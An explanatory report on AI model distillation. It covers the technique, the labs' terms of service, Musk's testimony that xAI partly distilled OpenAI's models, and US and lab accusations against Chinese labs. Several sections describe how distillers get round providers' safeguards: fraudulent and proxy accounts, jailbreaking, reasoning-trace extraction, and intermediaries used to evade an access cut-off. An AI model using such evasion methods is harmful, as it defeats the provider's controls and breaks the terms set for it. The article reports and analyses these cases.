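# Musk's admission that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, and the US accusations against Chinese AI labs

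## What distillation is and what the labs' terms forbid

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, the teacher. Companies use it mainly to make small, cheap models that behave much like large, expensive ones, but a company can also distill a competitor's model. On 30 April 2026 Elon Musk testified that his company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had "partly" distilled the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By then OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and the US government were accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers of distilling American models, and calling it theft and a threat to national security.

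### The 2015 method

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The most accurate systems of the time were very large networks, or groups of networks whose predictions were averaged, and these took too much computation to run for large numbers of users. The researchers proposed training the big system first and then training a small network to imitate it.

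A network that sorts images gives every possible class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Much of what the network has learned shows in the probabilities of the wrong answers, which a label naming only the right answer leaves out. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network shown a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot".

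Because these probabilities are so small, they have almost no effect on training. The remedy is to flatten the distribution with a number *T*, the temperature. For a class *i* with logit *z*, the probability becomes

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 this gives the network's normal probabilities, and a higher *T* makes them more even. The student then minimises a weighted sum of two errors. With a weight α, as in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020), the sum is

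$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

Here *y* is the correct label, *p* the teacher's probabilities, *q* the student's, and the raised number the temperature. *H* is the cross-entropy, a measure of error that is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target. The factor *T*² keeps the teacher's part of the sum from losing influence as the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results by giving the correct labels considerably less weight than the teacher's probabilities.

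An invented example shows what the second term adds. Suppose the teacher's logits for the photograph are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At *T* = 1 its probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At *T* = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. A student with logits of 10 for BMW, 0 for garbage truck and 4 for carrot gives BMW the same probability as the teacher does, but ranks carrot above truck. Measured against the correct label, its error is 0.0025, the same as the teacher's, so training on the label alone cannot correct that ranking. Measured against the teacher's softened probabilities, its error is 0.895, compared with 0.802 for a student that matches the teacher exactly. Training to reduce this error therefore raises the student's logit for truck and lowers its logit for carrot.

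Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. After they adjusted one setting, its built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

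Today's labs distil their own models for the same reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which is mostly an accusation against three Chinese labs, calls the method legitimate and notes that frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash series, which Google distils from its larger Gemini models. Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, added that academics commonly distil the big companies' models in their research. Most people in the field accept this as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

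### Why outsiders work from text

A chatbot's language model produces text one token at a time, a token being roughly three quarters of an English word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a lab distilling its own model can record them all. Customers use the model through an API, an interface that lets a program send a prompt and receive an answer, usually for a fee per token. The API returns the tokens the model picked and, at most, the probabilities of a few alternatives. Two labs' models also tend to split text into tokens differently, so the full probabilities would be awkward to match even if a customer had them.

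The outsider therefore collects answers and trains the student to reproduce them word for word:

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* with index *t* is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer. This is ordinary training on text, except that the teacher generated the text. The 2015 method gave the student a whole distribution at every step, but here the student gets only the token the teacher produced. Each example therefore carries less information, and the outsider makes up for it with more examples and better-chosen prompts. Toner described this as the common form today, a method of producing synthetic training data, and distinguished it from the 2015 technique, which was designed for image and speech recognition. This form of distillation is one part of a longer training process and cannot copy a model wholesale, because the teacher's parameters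 never leave its owner's servers.

### Four uses of a rival's model

The plainest case of distillation is training a model on a rival's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one such project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

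A developer can also train on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. A trace shows the student how to solve a hard problem, which the answer alone does not. If the rival's model does not display its working, a developer can ask it to reconstruct some. Anthropic reports prompts in which DeepSeek gave Anthropic's model, Claude, a finished response and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. Training on such text is also distillation, even when the reconstructed reasoning differs from what the teacher actually computed, because the student learns from it in the same way as from answers.

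In grading, the student writes its own answers, the rival's model scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning with the rival's model as the "reward model", the part that supplies the score. The student doesn't have to train on any text the teacher wrote, but it improves only because the teacher's scores determine how it changes. Grading therefore counts as distillation under a definition that covers judgements as well as outputs. It also counts under Toner's definition, in which the outputs of a more advanced model improve a less advanced one, because a score is an output.

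Testing a model against a rival's is not distillation. A developer may ask both models the same questions and compare the results, or ask the rival's model to check whether an answer is right. As long as people only read the results, no parameter of the developer's model changes. But if the developer then discards training examples that the rival's model marked as wrong, or uses its marks as rewards in training, the rival's judgements affect the developer's model, and this is grading rather than testing. Musk's testimony touches on both training and validation, and only the first is distillation.

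### The terms of service

The large American labs all let customers own the answers they pay for but restrict what customers may do with them. These restrictions are contract terms, and breaching them may or may not also be unlawful in some other way.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses forbids customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The ban has two exceptions. Customers may use output to build models that mainly classify or organise data, if they don't distribute those models or sell access to them, and to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. The agreement separately prohibits "model extraction or stealing attacks", trading in API keys and getting around usage limits. A customer who breaks these rules loses the agreement's protection against claims for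 lost profits. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. The Reuters report of November 2026 still describes a ban on developing competing models, subject to exceptions.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, ban using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", with no exceptions. They also prohibit extracting output by automated means, which rules out most distillation through an ordinary ChatGPT account, whatever its purpose.

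Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Helping someone else do so is also a breach. A support page, Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, allows customers to train tools that do not compete with Claude, such as sentiment analysers, summarisers and search tools, but not general-purpose chatbots. The page also prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is not quite consistent with allowing summarisers, since a customer who trains one on Claude's summaries does exactly that. Anthropic says that models trained on Claude's answers lack its safety measures and escape its monitoring, and that customers should not use its investment to build direct competitors. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are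 stricter in wording, since their ban on competing products extends to developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".

Toner told the senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each judged that the Chinese labs' distillation breached their terms, because it was meant to train models that would compete directly with theirs.

xAI has imposed such rules on its own customers too. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for consumers barred them from distilling the service, from "distilling model data" and from developing competing models with its output. For business customers, an earlier edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* ruled out using the service to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with" it. Even the licence under which xAI lets people download one of its models forbids training other general-purpose models on that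 model's outputs.

The company now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, and its current business terms go further than OpenAI's. Under the business *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, customers may not use output to train any AI system, competing or not, unless their order form permits it. The consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), of the same date, leaves the list of prohibited uses to a separate policy.

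Most of these bans depend on the word "compete", which none of the contracts defines. Some also use verbs broad enough to cover conduct that isn't technically distillation. For example, a company that tests its chatbot against ChatGPT and then fixes the weaknesses it finds has arguably used OpenAI's output to "develop" a competing model.

The labs' rules about location are separate from their rules about training. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and its commercial terms bind customers to its list of supported regions. OpenAI's business agreement also limits use to a published list of countries and territories, which omits mainland China. SpaceXSI's business terms exclude people and firms on sanctions lists and places under comprehensive US sanctions, but those sanctions do not cover China as a whole, so the clause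 does not exclude Chinese customers in general. A Chinese firm that uses Claude to draft its invoices therefore breaks Anthropic's regional rule, and if it trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers, it breaks the training rule as well. An American company with an account in its own name can break only the training rule.

### Authorised, unauthorised and adversarial distillation

Distillation is authorised when the teacher model's owner permits it, as when a lab distils its own models, or a customer has written approval or stays within an exception in the terms of service. Otherwise it is unauthorised, usually because the terms forbid it. The technique may be identical in both cases.

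The US government uses the narrower term "adversarial distillation" for large, organised, unauthorised distillation that relies on deception or evades limits on access. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy put the term into official use on 23 April 2026 with NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, NSTM-4 describes industrial-scale conduct that involves coordinated use of proxy accounts, which hide the real user's identity, and jailbreaking, which means prompting a model in ways that defeat its safeguards. The memorandum attributes this conduct to foreign entities, mainly in China, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its phrase "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems".

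A day earlier, Toner had used the term more loosely in the Senate, for Chinese firms' distillation of American models in breach of the labs' terms. Anthropic prefers "distillation attacks". The government's sense is the most useful of the three for comparing companies, because evidence can establish scale and deception, and neither depends on nationality. A start-up that asks ChatGPT a few thousand questions from an account in its own name, and trains a competing chatbot on the answers, has distilled without authorisation but not adversarially. If it spread millions of questions over hundreds of accounts under false names, it would meet the government's description wherever it was based.

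## What Musk admitted, and what is reported about xAI

Musk made his admission about OpenAI under oath, in a trial that was not about distillation. A separate account, based on unnamed people inside xAI, describes much more extensive conduct involving Anthropic's Claude.

### The lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He later sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and its investor Microsoft in federal court in Oakland, California. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) reports that Musk alleged Altman and Brockman had won $38 million in donations from him by promising a nonprofit, then turned to a for-profit business to enrich themselves. His legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He sought $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm,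 the removal of Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's return to nonprofit status.

xAI came into the case through the question of Musk's motives. OpenAI argued that he had sued to slow its growth and bolster xAI, which he launched as a competitor in 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, pursued this theme in cross-examination. As Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* recounts, Musk had told the court that AI could end up "killing us all" if people seeking a profit controlled it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He did not have to elaborate, because SpaceX had recently bought xAI and was in a "quiet period", when US securities rules limit what a company may say before it sells shares to the public.

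The trial also revealed a text message from early 2025 in which Musk apparently asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about joining a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, notes that Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI shortly afterwards. A question about distillation suited OpenAI's defence because Musk was telling the jury that "you just can't steal a charity", while his own company had been using OpenAI's technology to compete with it.

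The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the final decision, with the jury's input. The claims concerned what OpenAI's founders had promised about its corporate form, so neither she nor the jury had to decide whether xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service.

### The exchange of 30 April

On Thursday 30 April, a week after the White House issued its memorandum on Chinese distillation, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had ever "distilled" technology from OpenAI. The fullest wording of the exchange comes from The New York Times, as quoted by TechRound. Musk answered, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." He also said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. Reuters, which had reporters in Oakland, likewise wrote that Musk said xAI had used OpenAI to train its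 models, and quoted his justification: "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

Other outlets worded Musk's answer slightly differently. Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, has "partially" where the Times has "partly", and Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) paraphrases the answer as "to some extent". These differences do not affect the substance, but a difference in tense might. MIT Technology Review, as cited by The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that xAI "partly" distills OpenAI's models, which suggests that the practice was still going on in April 2026. Semafor wrote that xAI had done so, which leaves open the possibility that the practice had ended.

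The remark about validation is harder to interpret, since testing a model against a rival's is not distillation. The Decoder concluded that it remained unclear whether, or how much, xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own.

That is probably too cautious. The lawyer asked about distillation, which is a way of training, and Musk did not deny it or say that xAI had only run tests. Both the Times and Reuters took him to mean training. His later sentence makes more sense as a mildly worded defence of what he had just conceded. It could also describe grading, a form of distillation that an engineer might loosely call validation. The testimony therefore supports the conclusion that xAI distilled OpenAI's models in some form, but not that it trained Grok on text those models had generated.

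Musk's admission is credible because he made it under oath and against his own interest. It gave OpenAI grounds to accuse xAI of breach of contract while SpaceX, xAI's new owner, was preparing to sell shares. His testimony is much weaker evidence about the details of the practice, because he runs several companies and may know that his engineers used OpenAI's models without knowing how they used them.

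Musk's claim that everyone distills needs separate evidence. Semafor agrees that distillation is common in the industry but says it is becoming less accepted, and dpa describes it as a frequent method of smaller companies, particularly in China. Neither names another large American lab that trained on a direct competitor's model without permission. xAI's case also differs from the kinds of distillation the industry accepts, because xAI was building a competing chatbot. Distillation can still breach a contract even if Musk is right about his competitors.

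### What "partly" leaves open

"Partly" might mean that some of Grok's training data came from OpenAI's models, that xAI distilled them for only some versions of Grok, or just that Musk half accepted the lawyer's description. Reuters' account of the day includes no further question on the matter, and none of the trial reports mentions a version of Grok, an OpenAI model, a date or a quantity.

"Partly" could describe almost any amount of distillation. It would be true of a company that had trained on a few thousand of OpenAI's answers to make a modest adjustment to its own model. It would also be true of one that had used tens of millions of answers at every stage of training and got a large share of its model's abilities from them.

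The date of the distillation determines which version of OpenAI's terms applied. OpenAI has revised its terms since xAI was founded in 2023, so the versions in force in 2025 and 2026 do not necessarily cover the training of the earliest Grok models. It also matters which OpenAI model was distilled, because a model such as o1, which reasons at length before it answers, could have taught Grok things that an older chatbot could not.

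Musk also did not explain how xAI obtained the outputs. If xAI paid for OpenAI's API in its own name and trained Grok on the answers, it probably broke the ban on developing competing models, but it hid nothing. If its staff ran automated queries through ordinary ChatGPT accounts, they would also have broken the ban on automated extraction. Or xAI may have gathered answers that other people had got from ChatGPT and posted online. Training on those is still distillation, but xAI would not have needed an OpenAI account to collect them, so a claim based on OpenAI's terms would be harder to make. Whether xAI's distillation was "adversarial", in the US government's term, depends on whether it deceived OpenAI or evaded any limit, and that is unclear without knowing how it got the outputs.

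OpenAI's side suggested that the distillation violated its terms of service, according to SFist, which drew on the San Francisco Chronicle's courtroom coverage. That reading of the terms is plausible because Grok competes with ChatGPT, but it is one party's position and the trial did not test it.

Semafor's reporter speculated that Musk might feel entitled to distill ChatGPT because he helped start the company and says it was later stolen. His lawsuit would not have given xAI the right to train on OpenAI's models even if he had won. He was asking for any money awarded to go to OpenAI's charity and for OpenAI to change its structure and leadership.

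xAI and OpenAI were also in court over trade secrets, with xAI as the accuser. It alleged that OpenAI had induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate its secrets. On 15 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, dismissed the suit because xAI had failed to show this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). It was the case's second dismissal, and in July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported. That dispute concerned what an employee took from xAI, not what xAI took from OpenAI's models.

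### The reports about Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic cut off xAI developers who had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Technology reporter Kylie Robison broke the story. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* relays an email she obtained, which xAI co-founder Tony Wu had sent to his team. Wu expected "a hit on productivity" but thought the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models".

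The email shows that xAI's engineers relied on Claude for their daily work, but not that xAI distilled it, because a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug is not training a model on the fix. Anthropic could still object, since its commercial terms forbid customers from using its service to build a competing product, whether or not they train a model on the output.

The allegation of distillation came in June, when The Information published Grace Kay's article *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*. Citing six people involved with the work, Kay described a long "cat-and-mouse game" in which xAI tried to use Anthropic's technology to develop its own products, even after Anthropic had cut off its access. According to The Decoder's summary, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI trained its coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months.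 After Anthropic revoked xAI's official access in January, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and through Blackbox AI, an intermediary that passes its customers' requests on to a model.

Programming suits this kind of training because a session with Claude leaves a record of the engineer's request, the code Claude wrote and often the commands it ran to test that code. A developer can save this record and train another model to reproduce Claude's part of it. Anthropic receives the same requests whether or not the developer does this, and cannot observe how the answers are used afterwards. Ordinary use of Claude as a programming assistant could therefore have produced training data as a by-product, although The Decoder does not explain how xAI collected its examples.

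The two later routes work because a company can block only the customers it recognises. An engineer's personal account looks like any other individual user's. Requests sent through an intermediary reach Anthropic as the intermediary's traffic, so blocking xAI's own accounts does not stop them. If xAI's engineers trained on what they obtained this way, they broke Anthropic's terms after the company had made its refusal clear. The Decoder does not report that Blackbox knew what the engineers were doing.

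Six people with direct involvement are a substantial basis for a news story, and Robison's earlier report independently supports the part about the cut-off. Unlike Musk, though, the six were not under oath. They are also unnamed, and outsiders cannot check how much each of them saw. xAI had also been through a turbulent year. According to The Decoder, four leaders of its coding work left within months, as did many of the co-founders. People who leave under those conditions may speak more freely about the company, but they may also have grievances.

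The reporting is weakest on what happened after January. The Decoder presents the use of personal accounts and Blackbox as a continuation of the training. Kay's opening description, that xAI sought to "tap into" Anthropic's technology to develop its own products, would also cover engineers who wanted their programming assistant back or who used Claude as a benchmark for their own model, neither of which is distillation. The reports are therefore fairly strong evidence that xAI got around the block, but somewhat weaker evidence that it kept training on Claude afterward. The Decoder also doesn't say how many accounts or exchanges were involved, so the scale is as uncertain as it is for OpenAI.

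Musk's testimony does not fill these gaps. He was answering a question about OpenAI, and he did not name Anthropic or Claude when he said that AI companies generally distill one another. His testimony does make the later story easier to believe, since he had already defended the practice in court as normal.

### The compute lease

According to The Decoder, Musk was meanwhile renting out computing capacity he had bought for AI instead of using it to train his own models. Anthropic rented some of it through SpaceX, and Google was also a customer. The arrangement was supposedly a stopgap. xAI had too few people to use the machines because its pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model, had shrunk to fewer than five. The company also lost two to three weeks of work when an employee accidentally deleted important training data.

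The lease is not permission to distill Claude. A company that rents out its computers gains no rights in the models that run on them, and Anthropic had withdrawn xAI's access months before Kay's article appeared. But the lease may affect how Anthropic responds. A lab that needs computing power has a practical reason not to sue the company that supplies it, and Musk's company has a similar reason not to provoke a customer. If Anthropic doesn't sue, that won't be good evidence that it thinks xAI did nothing wrong.

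## What OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese labs of

Musk admitted to distillation but gave no figures. American companies and agencies have published large figures and detailed descriptions in their accusations against Chinese labs, and the labs they name have mostly not replied. The accusations began with DeepSeek in January 2025 and covered six companies by September 2026.

### The first claims about DeepSeek

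The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 writes a reasoning trace before it answers. It rivalled some of the best American models and appeared to have cost very little to train. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

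OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied them. Nolan (2025), reporting for Fortune, noted that o1's visible answers also proceed step by step, which might be enough to train a rival model. Nolan added that OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data. Every later accusation has the same problem, because the accuser cannot inspect the servers used for training.

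One early clue was that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often called itself ChatGPT. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, treats this as a sign of very extensive distillation. It is a weak sign, because by late 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages could pick up the name without its developer sending OpenAI a prompt. Mahmood also estimates that DeepSeek's researchers at first used only a few accounts to collect a few thousand examples, which seems too few to count as very extensive distillation.

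In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to create R1.

### OpenAI's letter to the House committee

OpenAI set out its accusations at length in *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*, a letter to the same committee on 12 February 2026. It accused several Chinese organisations but singled out DeepSeek.

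OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Reuters' account in The News International. It said these accounts reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI based this on an internal review, and it also described networks that resold its services without permission. It added that DeepSeek employees had developed code to query American models and automatically collect their outputs for distillation.

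OpenAI introduced the claim about the accounts with "We have observed" and the claim about the code with "We also know". The press accounts of the letter do not explain how OpenAI knew about the code. Automated requests leave regular patterns, which OpenAI could have noticed in its own traffic, but it referred to "US AI models" in general, and it does not handle other companies' traffic. It may have learned about the code from another lab or from something DeepSeek's staff had published.

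OpenAI worded its claim about training more cautiously. It said it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier ...", both OpenAI's and those of other American labs, according to Defense One (2026). OpenAI is inferring DeepSeek's purpose from its access, which is reasonable because an AI developer that automatically collects a rival's answers probably means to train on them.

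The disguise is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because OpenAI's regional limits meant that a DeepSeek engineer in China would have needed an intermediary even to get help with a program. The evidence of distillation has to come from what the accounts' users asked for.

According to Semafor's summary of the letter, OpenAI looks in particular for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. It uses machine learning and human reviewers to find them. All three behaviors can be innocent. For example, a company choosing between chatbots will score their answers, and a researcher may generate thousands of artificial examples for a study. Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate customers.

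In the letter, OpenAI also described a change in technique, to "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Mahmood reports that the pipelines now used OpenAI's models to filter training data and replace human raters, as well as to supply answers. Filtering and rating also count as distillation, because the judgements of OpenAI's models shape the model being trained.

Besides DeepSeek, OpenAI's letter accused others. OpenAI reported suspicious activity by several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, and occasionally by users in Russia. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI said they had used its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors through distillation. This means the outputs would be useful for training, but OpenAI did not claim that all these organisations trained on them.

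OpenAI's broader charge was that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American labs had developed. It warned that models that copy a capability often lose its safeguards, which matters most in biology and chemistry. It also said DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says OpenAI also alleged potential efforts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Bloomberg's account contains only the general warning about safeguards.

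OpenAI made a fairly modest request, at least in the passage Mahmood quotes. It recommended that the government work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". It also told the committee that distillation has legitimate uses, and that its objection was to "imitation frontier AI models" built from its outputs. OpenAI's business terms take a similar position.

OpenAI gains if lawmakers attribute DeepSeek's success to copying, because it charges for its best services and has invested billions of dollars in infrastructure, while DeepSeek's chatbot has no monthly subscription. But the letter also reflected poorly on OpenAI, since it showed that a year of attempts to block distillation had not stopped it. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, called the conduct part of a Chinese Communist Party playbook, "steal, copy, and kill", and said that DeepSeek had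 "ripped off" OpenAI. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Google's and Anthropic's reports

On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a report on attempts to copy Gemini. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to draw out the model's reasoning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington. Google did not name the culprit. The Deep View quotes Google as describing attacks by "private sector entities all over the world" and by researchers.

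Toner and Mahmood list Google among the companies that have reported distillation by Chinese firms, but CNAS notes that Google did not identify who was responsible. Google's report is good evidence that people in many countries try to distill American models, but it adds little to the case against any Chinese lab.

Eleven days later, on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the company at the centre of OpenAI's letter.

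The labs wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax focused on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also sought data analysis, image understanding and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek used Claude for reasoning and grading. It also had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

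Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

The case against MiniMax is the most convincing, because Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models, so the switch is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence when combined with the prompts, which Anthropic says were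 highly repetitive and concentrated on a few skills.

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the report to make its evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter, but the report only describes that evidence. It includes no logs or account records, and its one sample prompt, a request to act as an expert data analyst, is an approximation of the real ones. Anthropic has reasons to withhold the raw logs, which could expose other customers and help distillers avoid detection. But without them, outsiders have to trust that Anthropic sorted the traffic correctly.

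### From the White House memorandum to Kimi K3

On 23 April the US government made the accusation itself in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that the government "has information indicating" that such campaigns were under way, according to PC Gamer, which quoted the Financial Times. The wording implies that officials had seen evidence, but the memorandum did not present it.

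Kratsios also claimed that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He said it also lets them remove security measures and, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The memorandum appeared while Trump was preparing for a May visit to Beijing, where Axios expected him to press for economic concessions. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

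The State Department then sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic's report had named the same three companies two months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation from China. The government may have had its own intelligence, but it could have made these public statements without any.

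Anthropic made its second disclosure in a letter to lawmakers in June. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators "affiliated with Alibaba" and with Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab. That was more than the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic called the campaign "brazen" because it came just weeks after the White House had promised to act. By Anthropic's dates, it began the day before the memorandum, though most of it took place afterwards.

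The letter also predicted that the campaign would help Chinese companies sooner match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted. It further predicted that American research spending would become a subsidy for rivals and that the Chinese military would benefit. Traffic records cannot confirm these predictions because they concern how the outputs would be used.

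In July attention turned to Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) covers claims that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios wrote on X that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation, but that large-scale, covert distillation to steal American technology was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials also alleged intellectual property theft.

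Anthropic announced the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. If the claims are right, Moonshot collected Fable's outputs and trained on them within about six weeks. The outputs would then probably have influenced only the later stages of K3's training, because the first stage takes longer than that and has to come before the rest.

OpenAI made no such accusation at first, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve Moonshot's models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the accusation but gives no count of accounts or exchanges, so OpenAI's claim is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

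### The September advisory

The government gave its fullest account on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly issued advisory AA26-251A, a technical warning to American companies. The agencies accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

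The table lists the advisory's claims about each company alongside Anthropic's counts. The claims come from the summaries in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | Anthropic's count of Claude exchanges | The advisory's main claims |
|---|---|---|
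| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Since late 2024, distilled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, partly for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Since mid-2025, distilled several models, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | In late 2025, distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen at customer service and multi-step tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Distilled Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model |
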